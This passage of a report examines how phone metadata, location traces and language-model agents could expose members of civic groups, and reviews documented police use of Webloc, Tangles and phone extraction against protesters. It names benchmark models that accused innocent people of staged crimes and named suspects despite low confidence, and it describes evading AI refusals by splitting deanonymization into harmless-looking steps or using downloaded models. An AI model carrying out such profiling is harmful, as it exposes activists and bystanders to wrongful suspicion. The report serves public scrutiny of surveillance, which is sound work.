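But people do not move independently. Suppose 500 of the 2,000 devices belong to people who live around the church hall. They are at home on most Tuesday evenings, so a search for devices near three meetings returns about 500 neighbours along with the twelve tenants. It also returns the choir that rehearses in the next room every week. Adding a tenth meeting to the search would hardly narrow the results. Commuters cause a similar problem even when the group changes its venue. If two halls are beside stations on the same railway line, and 200 people pass both at about seven every evening, about 200 devices will be near both meetings instead of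 four.

Farzanehfar and colleagues also assume that people's traces are independent, and they argue that links between particular individuals hardly affect the average over a large population. The assumption is reasonable for their purpose, but it fails for a civic group, whose members arrange to be in the same place.

An analyst can remove some of the innocent devices by discarding phones that stay near the hall overnight or are also there on evenings without a meeting. A group that moves between three distant halls to avoid attention may make itself easier to find, because the people who live near one hall are no longer near every meeting. This brings the correct answer closer to 0.008.

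The calculation also assumes that a phone appears in the data whenever its owner attends a meeting. Baudoux's sample held about 100 million locations, an average of seven per device per day. If these were recorded at random times, a phone would have about a 45% chance of being recorded at least once during a two-hour meeting. If twelve tenants whose phones are in the data attended three such meetings, about five would be recorded at each meeting and about one at all three. Real coverage is likely to be far more uneven, since some apps report locations constantly and others hardly ever. An analyst could instead search for phones recorded at any three of ten meetings, which would find more of the tenants but also more passers-by.

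Finding a group that nobody yet suspects is harder still. A million devices form about 500 billion pairs. If routine and coincidence made one pair in a million look like regular companions, the search would return 500,000 false matches, while the twelve tenants form only 66 pairs. Groups are therefore easiest to find when they advertise a meeting or have one known member.

### Recognising people by their contacts

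A tenant worried about this might buy a new phone, but the new number would help less if the pattern of calls stayed the same. In *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, Creţu, Monti and colleagues (2022) tested how recognisable such patterns are, using 35 weeks of call and text records for 43,606 customers of a mobile operator. The records had codes in place of phone numbers.

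For each person and week, the researchers' software summarised behaviour such as the number of contacts and the timing of calls. A neural network then combined the person's summary with those of their contacts to produce a profile, which is a list of numbers. The researchers trained the network to produce similar profiles for the same person in different weeks and very different profiles for different people. To recognise somebody from a new week of data, the software picked the most similar profile in the old data. It could not look for familiar phone numbers, because it treated the codes as different in each person's records.

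Given one week of call and text records for a target and the target's contacts, the software identified the target 52.4% of the time. A random guess would be right once in 43,606 tries. The target was among the ten closest matches 77.2% of the time. An earlier method's accuracy on the same task was 0.3%. Accuracy declined slowly as the records aged and was still 24.3% after 20 weeks.

The software did much better when it could also see the contacts' records. With only the target's own calls and texts, it was right 14.7% of the time, and 5.8% after 20 weeks. A phone company or the police could get the contacts' records, but a landlord probably could not. Bluetooth data, in which each phone logged the other phones nearby, revealed more than calls and texts. In four weeks of this data from 587 university students, a student could be recognised from direct contacts alone 26.4% of the time.

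The experiment made the attacker's task easier by always including the target in the old data. In an investigation, the owner of a new phone might not be in the old records, and the software would still return its closest match. Even with that advantage in the experiment, the software's first choice was wrong nearly half the time.

A phone company would have an advantage over the researchers because it can see its customers' numbers. It could search directly for a new number that calls the same eleven neighbours as one that has just gone quiet. However, nobody in the study was trying to avoid recognition. Accuracy dropped in weeks with a national holiday, when routines changed, so a tenant who changed habits as well as numbers might be harder to match. People who called and texted more were generally easier to recognise, which is a disadvantage for organisers.

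Much of the research on contact networks uses old records. *Temporal social network modeling of mobile connectivity data with graph neural networks*, from December 2025, uses data from one country's phone users between 2007 and 2009. The paper's reason is that messaging apps were less common then, so call records gave a fuller picture of people's real relationships. This suggests that call records now miss much of what a group does, such as the tenants' chat.

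### From a name to a role

The Stanford team also tried to work out what the calls meant. Of the 546 volunteers in *MetaPhone* (Mutchler, 2014), 8% had phone contact with a religious organisation, 4% with a politician or a campaign, and some with labour unions. The researchers considered it highly probable that somebody who contacts a campaign supports the candidate, but they did not test this, and people also ring campaigns to complain.

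The researchers could test religion because some volunteers had stated theirs on Facebook. They guessed that each person shared the faith of the religious organisation they called most, and were right for 11 people out of 15. With a sample that small, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 45% and 92%.

Combinations of calls often revealed more than single calls. One volunteer had long calls with cardiologists and short ones to a hotline for a device that monitors irregular heartbeats. Another repeatedly called a shop specialising in a type of semi-automatic rifle, and also a manufacturer of such rifles. Public sources supported the inferences that the first had an irregular heartbeat and the second owned one of these rifles. In three other cases, the researchers' guesses remain unchecked because they considered the subjects too sensitive to ask the volunteers about. Chicago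 Policy Review reports that the researchers also used the locations of businesses in each call log to infer where volunteers lived, and matched the city on the volunteer's Facebook profile in 57% of cases.

Organising a rent campaign leaves a less distinctive pattern than heart disease, because no hotline exists solely for people who do it. Calls to a tenants' advice line might come from the group's leader or from somebody with a broken boiler. (Software can also identify people from what they write, but that is evidence from content.)

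In a December 2026 study, *From Packets to Patterns*, Mahmood, El-Shahawy and colleagues attempted subtler inferences. They recruited 42 students who sent their phones' encrypted traffic through the researchers' server for seven weeks. The researchers could see when data moved, how much moved and which internet domains it went to. Traffic patterns correlated with the students' own reports of stress, loneliness and poor sleep. Week-to-week changes in a student's traffic were related mainly to loneliness and sleep, while stress was related mostly to lasting differences between students.

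Only 25 of the 42 students produced enough data to analyse, and an association across 25 people does not show that the software could tell whether a particular student was lonely. The traffic showed that a phone was using a messaging service, but not whom its owner was messaging. An observer with this data could see that a tenant was unusually busy online before a rent deadline, but would have to guess why.

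Guessing becomes much easier once the observer knows one person's role. The journalist Jack Poulson told CPJ about meeting a source who worked for a company that tracks devices. The source realised that if both their phones were in the data, the company could probably work out that they had spoken, so the source broke off contact. Meeting a known reporter was suspicious enough, even if the source's other movements were ordinary. An observer might likewise suspect a neighbour who only gives a known organiser a lift on Tuesdays.

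None of these researchers tried to identify the members of a present-day civic group and checked the result against its real membership. Such a test would need the group's consent, an accurate list of members, and records for the neighbours, choir singers and commuters around them, most of whom never agreed to take part. Without such a test, nobody can say how often an analyst would mistake a bystander for an organiser. Healy's exercise comes closest, but it used a list of people whom a historian already knew to be involved.

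## Experiments on identification and profiling by language models

In the experiments on contact and location records, researchers had to choose the directories, discard numbers that everyone calls and decide what a series of calls might mean. Language models can now do much of this work.

Older software for linking records mostly looked for an identifier that two data sets shared, such as a name or a phone number. Just Security reports that US immigration officers used a Palantir tool called FALCON-SA in this way to connect people across government and commercial databases. An analyst first had to sort the material into categories. A language model can read a leaflet, a forum post and the minutes of a residents' meeting without that sorting. It might connect all three to the tenants' group because each contains a complaint about the same broken lift, even if no name appears in more than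 one.

An analyst can also start with a question instead of a suspect. Just Security gives the example of asking who in a data set is likely to take part in a protest against the immigration agency. One person could search a whole city's records for the answer, a task that would once have taken a roomful of readers. Experiments so far give mixed evidence on whether such answers would be right.

### Linking accounts to people

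The best-known results come from *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026). Its experiments gave large language models (LLMs) text that people had written, not metadata.

The first experiment used 338 members of the discussion site Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles on their account pages, so the researchers knew who everyone was. A language model summarised each person's posts and removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers. The researchers then gave the summary to an agent, a language model that can search the web and choose its own next step. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 people, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times and gave no name for the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were right.

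Each profile cost between $1 and $4, so profiling 100,000 people, about as many as CONUS Intel had on file, would cost between $100,000 and $400,000. Most of those people would have written far less online than a regular Hacker News user, so many of the profiles would contain little information.

People who link an account to their own name have little reason to hide clues in their posts, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that such people are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous users. The agent did less well on Reddit, where it named 13 of 25 academics and 9 of 36 people who had discussed their careers in software. A more realistic test used interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent appeared to identify 9 of 33, but the researchers had no list of correct answers and had to judge the matches themselves.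 The scientists had also described research they had published under their own names, which is easier to look up than anything most tenants have done.

The second experiment worked in the opposite direction. It started with a known person's LinkedIn profile and looked for that person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. A landlord would face the same task when trying to find out which tenant runs an anonymous account that posts photographs of mould. The method has four steps:

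1. Extract: a language model reads each person's text and writes a short profile covering such things as jobs, places and interests.
2. Search: software converts every profile into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. It then retrieves the 100 accounts closest to the target.
3. Reason: a cheap language model picks the likeliest of the 100, or none of them, and a more capable one compares that account with the target in detail.
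4. Calibrate: the second model gives a confidence score, and the researchers keep only the matches above a chosen threshold. A higher threshold leaves fewer matches, but more of them are right.

Precision is the share of accepted matches that are correct, and recall is the share of people whom the method finds. With the threshold set for 99% precision, recall was 45.1% across 987 people. An older method, which compared fixed attributes such as employers and programming languages, had a recall of 0.1%. The extract and search steps alone reached 4.4%, so most of the improvement came from having a model read the shortlist, work that used to take up an investigator's day.

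Every person in this test had an account among the 89,000, but most tenants would not. People who write more are also easier to identify. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues tried to match people's posts in Reddit's main film forum with their posts in smaller ones. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for people who had mentioned just one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more. A tenant who posts once under a new name is therefore fairly safe, but the member who writes the group's weekly update is much more exposed.

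Identifying an author is also easier when the candidates are already known. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested whether an agent could work out who had written unsigned news articles. When the agent had to find candidates by searching the web, its list of 20 included the true author for only 1.2% of articles. When it was given a database of authors and samples of their work, the figure rose to 78.1%. The agent ran on a model from April 2025, and newer ones may search better. But a landlord doesn't need to search, because the tenancy list already names every candidate.

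### Affiliations on a phone

In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) tested what a language model could infer from data on people's phones, including the contacts and calendar that even a tenant who never posts anything has. They built an app called PRIVA-SEE and paid 465 adults in the United States to install it on their own phones. The app collected up to 5,000 contacts, up to 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, the phone's current location and ten photos that it selected as likely to be revealing. Two open-weight Llama models, which anyone can download and run, analysed this data on a university's computers. The system took under three minutes on average to produce five inferences about the phone's owner, who then rated them.

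Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences accurate, 16.7% somewhat accurate, and 30.9% somewhat or extremely inaccurate. These percentages don't show what share of political activists the system could detect, because the models chose what to guess about and kept the guesses that seemed most sensitive, specific and likely to be right, and nobody measured how many real affiliations they missed. Some guesses were also vague enough to fit many people, such as one about a suburban homeowner with "a moderate to high income level".

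About 11% of the inferences concerned relationships, 4.5% religion and 2.4% politics. In one case, the system inferred that the owner was active in local Democratic politics, possibly as a precinct chair (a neighbourhood party official), from a contact labelled "Precinct Chair" and another listed under "Democratic Poll Greeting". It linked a second person to conservative organisations through a state-level anti-abortion or family group in their contacts, and a third to a Unitarian congregation through events in their calendar. It also inferred that one participant was Mormon because many Mormons lived nearby. The participant confirmed that this was correct, but the same reasoning would have mislabelled any non-Mormon neighbours.

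Most of these clues were words someone had typed into a phone, so they are content, not metadata. A phone company's records would show calls to the precinct chair's number, but not the label. The study still gives reason to worry about contact lists. If one tenant saves eleven neighbours under "rent group", any app allowed to read that tenant's contacts can obtain the membership list, even if the other eleven have been careful.

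Nearly a quarter of the inferences in Radway and colleagues' study were about the owner "or someone close to them". Among the errors that participants explained, 11.9% were true of a different person, such as a daughter who rode horses. Another 18.7% had the timing wrong, and one participant objected that they "[were] involved but no longer am". An observer using such a system to find organisers could easily mistake an organiser's sister or a former member of the group for an organiser.

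### Location traces and call records

Tests on metadata itself are scarcer. Two from 2026 come closest, and both used simulated records.

*Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) describes an experiment with 43 people in Switzerland who agreed to supply their real home and work addresses. The researchers generated three weeks of artificial phone locations around those addresses and added some false leisure stops. A group of agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 found where each phone spent its nights and its working days, and converted the two places into addresses. The agents looked up the home in a federal register of buildings to see how many dwellings it contained. Finally, they searched directories, company websites and social media for a person who fitted both places.

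The agents offered 19 names, of which 18 were right. Those 18 were 42% of the participants, or 72% of the 25 whom the researchers had judged identifiable from public sources. Each attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24, with no human involvement. In a 2007 study that Thees and colleagues cite for comparison, John Krumm used a free phone directory to name about 5% of 172 drivers from real location traces. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different data and directories. Real traces from a broker would also be messier than the simulated ones, and the building register is Swiss, although many countries have something similar.

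The twelve tenants would have some protection against this system. The researchers designed it to lower its confidence when a home was in a building with several dwellings, and it could stop altogether at a large apartment block. The tenants would have less protection against their landlord, who may well have asked for proof of employment before letting the flats and could match a phone's workplace to a tenant.

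Finding a group takes much more than naming one phone's owner. *Kierston & KierstonBench* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) tested language models on tasks closer to finding a group. The study simulated the daily lives of about 125,000 invented residents of Allentown, Pennsylvania, and generated the records that phone companies, banks, number-plate cameras and public offices would hold about them. Sixteen models had twenty minutes per task to search the records, but could not see the underlying simulation. A fully correct answer scored 1, declining to answer scored 0, and wrong names reduced the score.

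| Task | Results for the 16 models |
|---|---|
| Name the other person on a call | All 16 correct |
| Give every kind of tie between two people | 7 correct, 9 declined |
| Name the person who left a location trace | 5 correct, 10 wrong, 1 declined |
| Decide whether an unannounced crowd has gathered, and where | 7 correct |
| List those taking part in a protest | Best score 0.36 |
| List everyone who was within 75 metres of a person for 15 minutes | Best score 0.28 |
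| List who met at a venue, and for how long | None above 0 |
| List the organisations a person belongs to | None above 0 |

The models were good at looking up a single link but bad at working out who belonged together. The last two tasks matter most to a civic group, since the simulated organisations include congregations, clubs and union branches. On this evidence, a language model with access to a city's records could not have produced the tenants' membership list.

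That evidence is limited, however. Each model was tested once on each task, and all sixteen were given the same example, which may have been unusually hard. The tasks concerned events on a single day, so a group that meets weekly had little chance to stand out. An analyst could also combine the older methods with a language model, using ordinary software to find phones that keep appearing together and the model to identify their owners, but neither study tested this. As with the older methods, there seems to be no published test on a civic group's real call logs or contact graph.

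One model, GPT-6 Astra, refused the protest task before running a single search, because political participation is sensitive. Such refusals are weak protection. Lermen and colleagues identify people by summarising, searching and ranking, and they doubt that AI companies can reliably block this, because each step looks harmless. If somebody runs a downloaded model on their own computers, as the PRIVA-SEE researchers did, no company monitors the requests.

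The same benchmark gave a good indication of the risk to bystanders. Five of its tasks were to work out who was responsible for a staged crime, and sixteen models attempted each one. None of the 80 attempts identified a culprit, and 53 accused an innocent person. Semenov and Dorofeev examined the answers of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. In the shooting cases, these models had ranked people by whether they owned guns, had criminal records or left the area afterwards. In a staged school shooting, this pointed to armed adults who had left, but the culprit was a student who had died at the scene. The models sometimes named suspects even when their own notes recorded low confidence.

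### False alarms

A search for organisers would produce many false alarms even if the software were far more accurate than this, because organisers are rare. Suppose that 500 of a city's 1,000,000 adults are organisers. A classifier, which is software that sorts people into categories, catches 90% of the organisers and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. It then flags

500 × 0.90 = 450 organisers and

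999,500 × 0.01 = 9,995 other people.

About 4% of the 10,445 people on the list are organisers. For half of them to be organisers, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than one person in about 2,200.

False alarms protect a group much better against a search of the whole city than against somebody who already suspects the building. If the landlord runs the same classifier on the 60 adults in one building, 12 of whom are in the tenants' group, it flags about 11 members and more often than not nobody else. Real performance would probably be worse, because neighbours who share an address and a repairs line look alike in the records. But even if the classifier also wrongly flagged a fifth of the other residents, just over half of the people flagged would be members.

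An analyst can also settle for finding fewer organisers. Suppose a stricter threshold catches only 10% of them but wrongly flags one other person in 100,000. The list then has about 60 names, and 50 of them are organisers. That would be enough for a police force that wants to arrest a few organisers, though it would be useless for counting how many the city has.

It is hard to establish whether any system can be that selective. Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, a version of their method would still find about 9% of those matches at 90% precision. That precision would allow a false match for only about one in a million of the accounts with no true match. The test included only about 5,000 such accounts, so the estimate must rest on a threshold at which none of them produced a false match. Zero errors in 5,000 is compatible with a true error rate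 of up to about 0.06%, and at that rate fewer than 2% of the method's matches would be right. A convincing test would need millions of accounts with no true match.

### When errors help and when they hurt

False alarms help a group when each one takes effort to act on. An investigator who could look into 20 people a week would need ten years to check 10,445 names, and the Army's experience with its files suggests that much of the list would go unread. A court or a cautious editor would also want better grounds than a 4% chance.

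Language models weaken this protection, because they can check the list too. At $2.24 a name, checking everyone on it again would cost about $23,000. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would leave 405 organisers and about 100 other people, so 80% of those left would be organisers. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If regular calls to an organiser made a neighbour look suspicious the first time, a second model reading the same records would probably repeat the error.

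The errors do most damage when nobody has to justify the consequences of a flag. Just Security mentions the refusal of immigration benefits, extra checks at the border and placement on a watchlist, which is almost impossible to challenge. It also cites a study in which five language models overestimated the probability that their answers were correct by 20% to 60%. Officials may trust such answers too readily, and may expect more blame for ignoring a correct flag than for acting on a false one.

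If the system automatically penalises everyone on the list, the 9,995 mistakes do not protect the 450 organisers, who are penalised too. The mistakes may even make the group's position worse, because contact with an organiser is one of the most likely reasons for a false flag. The bystanders penalised would therefore include many of the friends and neighbours the group hoped to recruit.

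## Surveillance systems known to be in use against civic groups

Governments have already bought software that could search for civic groups in location data. Most of what the public knows about this software comes from contracts, leaked manuals, freedom-of-information requests, court files and a few official admissions. These sources are good evidence of what an agency paid for, but they seldom record what analysts searched for or whether the results were right.

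An agency may buy surveillance software and hardly use it. *Uncovering Webloc* (2026), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reports that the sheriff's office in Pinal County, Arizona, paid about $90,000 in 2022 and 2023 for Webloc, which searches ad-based location data, and Tangles, which searches social media and the web. The office's spokesperson later told a reporter that one of its analysts had used the system only "a few times". The Israeli company Cobwebs Technologies developed both products, and the American firm Penlink has sold them since the two companies merged in 2023.

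### From a phone app to a police screen

Suppose one of the tenants has a weather app with permission to use the phone's location. The app's developer has included another company's tracking code, called a software development kit (SDK), perhaps for the income. This code sends out records containing the phone's advertising ID, its coordinates, the time and sometimes the names of nearby Wi-Fi networks. Brokers resell both these records and data from advertising auctions. Citizen Lab could not establish exactly where Webloc's records come from today.

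A police analyst using Webloc can draw a boundary on a map and get a list of the phones recorded inside it. The analyst can also search for phones that appeared in two or more places during a given period, which could identify people who meet repeatedly. In one sample screen, a search of areas in Italy and Romania returned 1,433 location records, and two devices had been in both countries. Release notes from September 2022 describe a tool that looks for connections between devices based on the places they have visited. Webloc can also send an alert when a new phone enters a watched area.

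In a 2021 proposal to the police in El Salvador, a reseller described the product's purpose as identifying the owners of phones. The reseller recommended the familiar method of working out where each phone's owner lives and works, and noted that the name of a Wi-Fi network may include a surname.

Webloc's best-known figure, 500 million devices each recorded at least once a month, comes from the same proposal. Another document, about a 2023 contract with a US law enforcement agency, includes a promise of three years of past data. Both are claims made to customers, and Citizen Lab could not check the current coverage. Even 500 million devices would be a minority of the world's several billion mobile phones, so most of the tenants' phones might be missing from the data, although coverage varies by region.

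For a small group, the three years of history may matter more than the number of devices. An analyst who first hears of the tenants in March could look up who was at the church hall in January, before anyone thought to leave their phone at home.

Penlink disputes Citizen Lab's findings, saying that they seem to rest on inaccurate information or a misunderstanding of its business, and that some concern products that no longer exist, but it did not specify which. The company maintains that Webloc contains only locations and device identifiers. Citizen Lab could not verify this, and the 2021 documents also show people's ages, genders and interests. Penlink adds that its suppliers obtain users' consent and filter out sensitive locations, which might protect the tenants if they met in a church hall but probably not if they met in a café.

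### What customers have done with Webloc

Citizen Lab confirmed customers in three countries. In the United States, they include the Navy's intelligence office, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and police departments in cities such as Los Angeles, Dallas and Durham. ICE agreed to pay up to $2.3 million for Webloc and Tangles for the year to September 2026. El Salvador's national police bought Webloc for 2021. Hungary's domestic intelligence service has used Webloc since at least 2022, and the Hungarian government bought six more licences in March 2026.

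Webloc's use elsewhere in Europe is largely secret. Citizen Lab sent 96 freedom-of-information requests to European and British authorities, and none confirmed using it. Of the 44 British police forces asked, 39 would neither confirm nor deny having it. The refusals don't prove that these bodies use Webloc, though some of them readily denied using competing products.

Figures on use are rare. The Los Angeles police ran 136 searches on the two Cobwebs products, Webloc and Tangles, in 2022 and 1,319 in 2023, but did not give separate figures for each product. Dallas police told a newspaper that they do not use Webloc widely.

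The most informative document is an internal report by the police in Tucson, Arizona, about their use of the system in 2023. They had bought it for sex-trafficking investigations, with money from the state's border security fund, but also used it to investigate the theft of thousands of dollars' worth of cigarettes. They searched for phones recorded near a series of thefts and burglaries, and found an apartment that the phone identifiers "kept ending up at after each crime". The data also led them to the bar where the suspect worked and to a former girlfriend. A police officer who was friends with a landlord could use the same kind of search to look for phones recorded near three tenants' meetings.

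Tucson police also used the system to monitor protests during visits by presidential and vice-presidential candidates. Citizen Lab's account does not make clear whether the police tracked phones at these protests or only read social media, and it mentions no resulting arrests. Even so, this is the closest any public document comes to showing a police force using purchased location data on a political gathering.

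### Tangles and the Portland dossiers

Tangles starts from a name, email address, phone number or username and searches for the person's accounts on social networks, forums and messaging services. It collects what the person has posted, who their friends are, whom they interact with and which events they attend. It uses these connections to build a social graph, which an analyst can search for groups of people who share friends or a workplace. Most of the graph comes from metadata rather than the content of posts, so a tenant who never posts could still appear in it by joining a tenant group's Facebook page.

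The US Department of Homeland Security signed a contract for the Cobwebs software in August 2020. The non-profit news organisation Unicorn Riot obtained the contract papers, and its article *Cobwebs Spy Software Locks Onto Protesters* reports an initial price of $587,510. The department required the software to find a target's "known or suspected associations". It also wanted a risk rating that took account of the target's associates and of keywords chosen by the user. A person's rating could therefore rise because of someone they knew. The papers do not show whether analysts relied on these ratings.

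Cobwebs saw monitoring protesters as a market for its surveillance tools. According to Citizen Lab, a leaked 2020 training manual used Black Lives Matter groups and a journalist as examples of people to monitor. A 2022 manual, written after the other party had taken power in Washington, explained how to target the protesters of 6 January 2021.

The best evidence of how an agency used Tangles is the Department of Homeland Security's review of its own intelligence work in Portland, Oregon, in June and July 2020. Federal agents were there in response to protests over the police killing of George Floyd, some of which had turned violent. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon obtained a nearly complete version of the review and released it in October 2022. *New report shows Department of Homeland Security gathered intel* (Selsky, 2022) describes the dossiers at the centre of the review, which staff called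 "baseball cards". They were usually one page long and listed a protester's criminal record, travel history, public social media and any damaging information in government files. Drafts also listed friends and family.

Officials wanted these dossiers partly to prove that the protesters had links to one another or a central leadership, but they did not succeed, according to OPB's *Senior Homeland Security leaders pushed unfounded antifa conspiracy at 2020 Portland protests* (2021). The acting head of the intelligence office, Brian Murphy, insisted on describing violent protesters as inspired by antifa, a loose movement of militant anti-fascists, although the review found no overwhelming intelligence about their motives or affiliations.

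Top officials asked for a dossier on everyone who took part. Murphy advised that the office could cover only people who had been arrested, and *Wyden Releases New Details About Surveillance and Interrogation of Portland Demonstrators* (2022), from Senator Ron Wyden's office, confirms that the department never carried out the larger plan. Some analysts refused to work on even the smaller one because many of the arrests were for trivial offences and they thought it might be illegal. Unicorn Riot reports that their managers replied that "requests from leadership are justification enough". The analysts objected by declining to compile pages by hand, so such objections would be a weaker obstacle if software could compile a thousand pages overnight.

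This is an official admission, so there is little doubt that the department used Tangles to gather protesters' profiles. It is less clear how much the department analysed the links between them, because the review describes Tangles only as a "social media aggregation tool", a phrase quoted in Unicorn Riot's *Aimed at Protests, Surveillance Contractor’s New Owners Expand Spy Tech Portfolio*. Officers did not use the dossiers to find the people described in them, whom they had already arrested.

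In Portland, the department obtained messages about protesters' routes from what appeared to be a private Telegram chat, possibly through an informant. Its leaders also pressed a unit that searches phones to ignore legal barriers, although the agency asking for help had not supplied a warrant or the required written request, according to Jefferson Public Radio (2021).

### Data-centre opponents in Philadelphia

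Opposition to AI data centres is usually local and concerns electricity bills, water and noise. Its organisers are often neighbours. In December 2025, the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center warned police around the country that "domestic violent extremists" were probably interested in attacking data centres. The Center is part of the Philadelphia Police Department and one of about 80 US fusion centres, where federal, state and local agencies pool intelligence.

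*Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) published the confidential bulletin's contents in June 2026. The bulletin's evidence consisted of news reports and social media posts, including one by an unnamed person who wanted to "burn down" data centres, a Facebook meme and references to a fictional revolt against machines in the novel *Dune*. The centre acknowledged that it had no specific information about plans to attack data centres in the area, but it listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk and named three planned data centres as possible sites of future protests.

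Police have a legitimate interest in threats of arson, but the First Amendment protects protest, and treating disruptive protest as a warning sign makes ordinary campaigners suspects. Pennsylvania has made a similar mistake before. In 2010, its governor apologised after the state's homeland security office paid a private firm for alarming reports on groups that included opponents of gas drilling.

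Everything known about the Philadelphia bulletin concerns the content of what people wrote in public. Citizen Lab's list of confirmed Webloc customers does not include the city's police, and Sledge and Biddle report no arrests. But the bulletin names places, so a police force with location software would know where to draw a search boundary and which public meetings to look at, and would have a written reason for doing so.

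### Two phones in Manchester

Statewatch's *UK police using Israeli tools to scrape devices of pro-Palestine activists* (2026) describes the case of a woman it calls Lena. In 2025, Greater Manchester Police raided her home, arrested her over alleged direct action against Israel's war in Gaza, and took her devices. Six months later, they told her they would take no further action.

Later that year, police arrested another young activist, Nara, over an allegedly non-violent action in 2024. The prosecution's evidence included a full transcript of messages from Signal, an end-to-end encrypted app, on Lena's phone. Some were "disappearing messages" that the app had deleted long before. The transcript bore the logo of Cellebrite, an Israeli company whose tools copy data from phones. Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, found a two-year, £3.4 million contract between Cellebrite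 and the Manchester force, and put the total value of the company's public contracts in the UK for 2023–2026 at £25 million.

This is device extraction, which does not require metadata analysis. Encryption protected the messages as they travelled between the two phones, but not once they were stored there. Statewatch does not report how the police first came to suspect either activist. Call or location records could have played a part, but so could an informant, a camera or a witness.

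The case is still the clearest warning in this evidence for a small group. One phone seized from a tenant in the building could hold the whole group chat, and its owner would not have to be guilty of anything. Lena faced no charge, but her messages became evidence against somebody else.

### Other countries

*The 'Authoritarian Use of Technology'*, published in October 2026 by the London-based campaign group Privacy International, collects cases from around the world involving five technologies: facial recognition, phone extraction, spyware, social media monitoring and mass interception of communications. The cases include facial recognition in Brazil and in Israel and the Occupied Palestinian Territories, and spyware in Egypt, Mexico, Sudan, Armenia and three Gulf states. The group's summary, published by EDRi as *New report documents authoritarian use of technology across the globe*, adds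 the monitoring of protesters on social media in Colombia and Mexico.

Few of these cases rest on metadata alone. Spyware takes over a phone and can copy its messages, photographs and contacts, switch on its microphone and track its location. A government that can do this to an organiser has little need to infer anything from call records. Interception, the category closest to metadata analysis, includes IMSI catchers, which imitate a phone mast so that nearby phones reveal their identifying numbers. An officer with one at a rally can list the phones present without buying data from a broker.

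Amnesty International's *Impact of Digital and AI-Assisted Surveillance on Assembly and Association Rights* describes how Serbian authorities unlawfully searched protesters' phones with Cellebrite tools, which they also used to install spyware secretly. Activists there also faced smear campaigns and criminal proceedings. In Thailand, Amnesty found that surveillance with Pegasus spyware had targeted women and LGBTI activists. Amnesty International (2026) reports that Argentina's government spent at least US$1.2 million on surveillance technology in 2024 and 2025, including tools for monitoring social media, though this figure is evidence of purchase rather than use.

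Amnesty also reports that automated tools from Palantir and Babel Street, including social media surveillance and large-scale data analysis, helped United States authorities target pro-Palestinian protesters and migrants for deportation. The risk of deportation may deter members without citizenship more than a fine or a night in a cell would.

In 2021 Facebook's parent company, Meta, banned Cobwebs from its platforms after finding that customers had also used Cobwebs's products to infiltrate closed groups with fake accounts and trick people into revealing information. According to Citizen Lab, Meta saw frequent targeting of activists and opposition politicians in Hong Kong and Mexico. Cobwebs called the findings false.

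### The official reasons and NSPM-7

Agencies usually justify these systems by citing serious crime. ICE's papers mention investigations of cross-border crime, and Penlink's reply to Citizen Lab refers to kidnapped children, human trafficking and possible terrorist threats. Connecticut's court marshals were unusually frank in the notice for their purchase of Cobwebs software, which mentioned monitoring "potential civil unrest" and "subversive groups" in connection with threats against judges and staff.

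In the United States, National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence*, now influences which groups federal investigators examine. President Trump signed it on 25 September 2025. It directs the Joint Terrorism Task Forces, made up of FBI agents and officers from other agencies, to investigate and disrupt networks behind political violence and intimidation. They are to investigate organisations and funders that support such acts, as well as the people who commit them, and to intervene before violence occurs. The memorandum also lists beliefs it describes as common among the perpetrators, including "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity" and extremism on migration, race and gender.

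The memorandum responds to real violence. It cites the killings of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk and the health-insurance executive Brian Thompson, and attempts on the lives of Trump and the Supreme Court justice Brett Kavanaugh. The day before Trump signed it, a gunman fired on an immigration office in Dallas and fatally wounded two detainees.

In each of these attacks, however, the authorities publicly identified a single attacker, and a map of civic groups and their contacts would probably not have revealed a person acting alone. The July 2025 shooting of a police officer, who survived, outside an immigration detention centre in Alvarado, Texas, is a better argument for studying networks, because prosecutors charged more than ten people, whom they described as an organised cell.

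NSPM-7 influences where investigators start, although it creates no new crime and no new power to obtain phone records. The starting point matters because searches around a known person or meeting produce far fewer false alarms than searches of a whole city. By associating certain opinions with violence, the memorandum encourages task forces to start with groups that hold those opinions. A group that opposes immigration raids is an obvious candidate. The tenants are unlikely to interest a terrorism task force, even if their leaflets criticise capitalism, unless somebody also reports a threat.

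Its defenders can reply that the text targets violence and intimidation, and that investigators have always considered motive. That point is fair when an investigation begins with a crime, but weaker when investigators aim to act before one happens, because beliefs and associations may then be most of what they have.

### How strong the evidence is in each case

The table grades the main cases by the strength of the evidence that software analysed metadata about a civic group or protest. "Proven" requires an official document or admission. "Likely" means that an agency used suitable software on protesters, but the published evidence does not establish which data the software analysed or how. "Possible" means only that the authorities had the capability to do this or could have obtained it.

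| Case | Automated metadata analysis | Arrest or charge |
|---|---|---|
| Portland, 2020 | Proven for gathering online profiles, likely for analysing links | Arrests came before the dossiers |
| Tucson, 2023 | Likely | None reported |
| Protesters facing deportation from the US | Likely | Deportation efforts, not criminal charges |
| Philadelphia, 2025 | Possible | None reported |
| Manchester, 2025 | Possible | Two arrests and one prosecution, with message content as evidence |
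| Hungary and El Salvador | Possible; both bought Webloc | None reported |
| Serbia | Possible | Criminal proceedings, alongside phone extraction and spyware |

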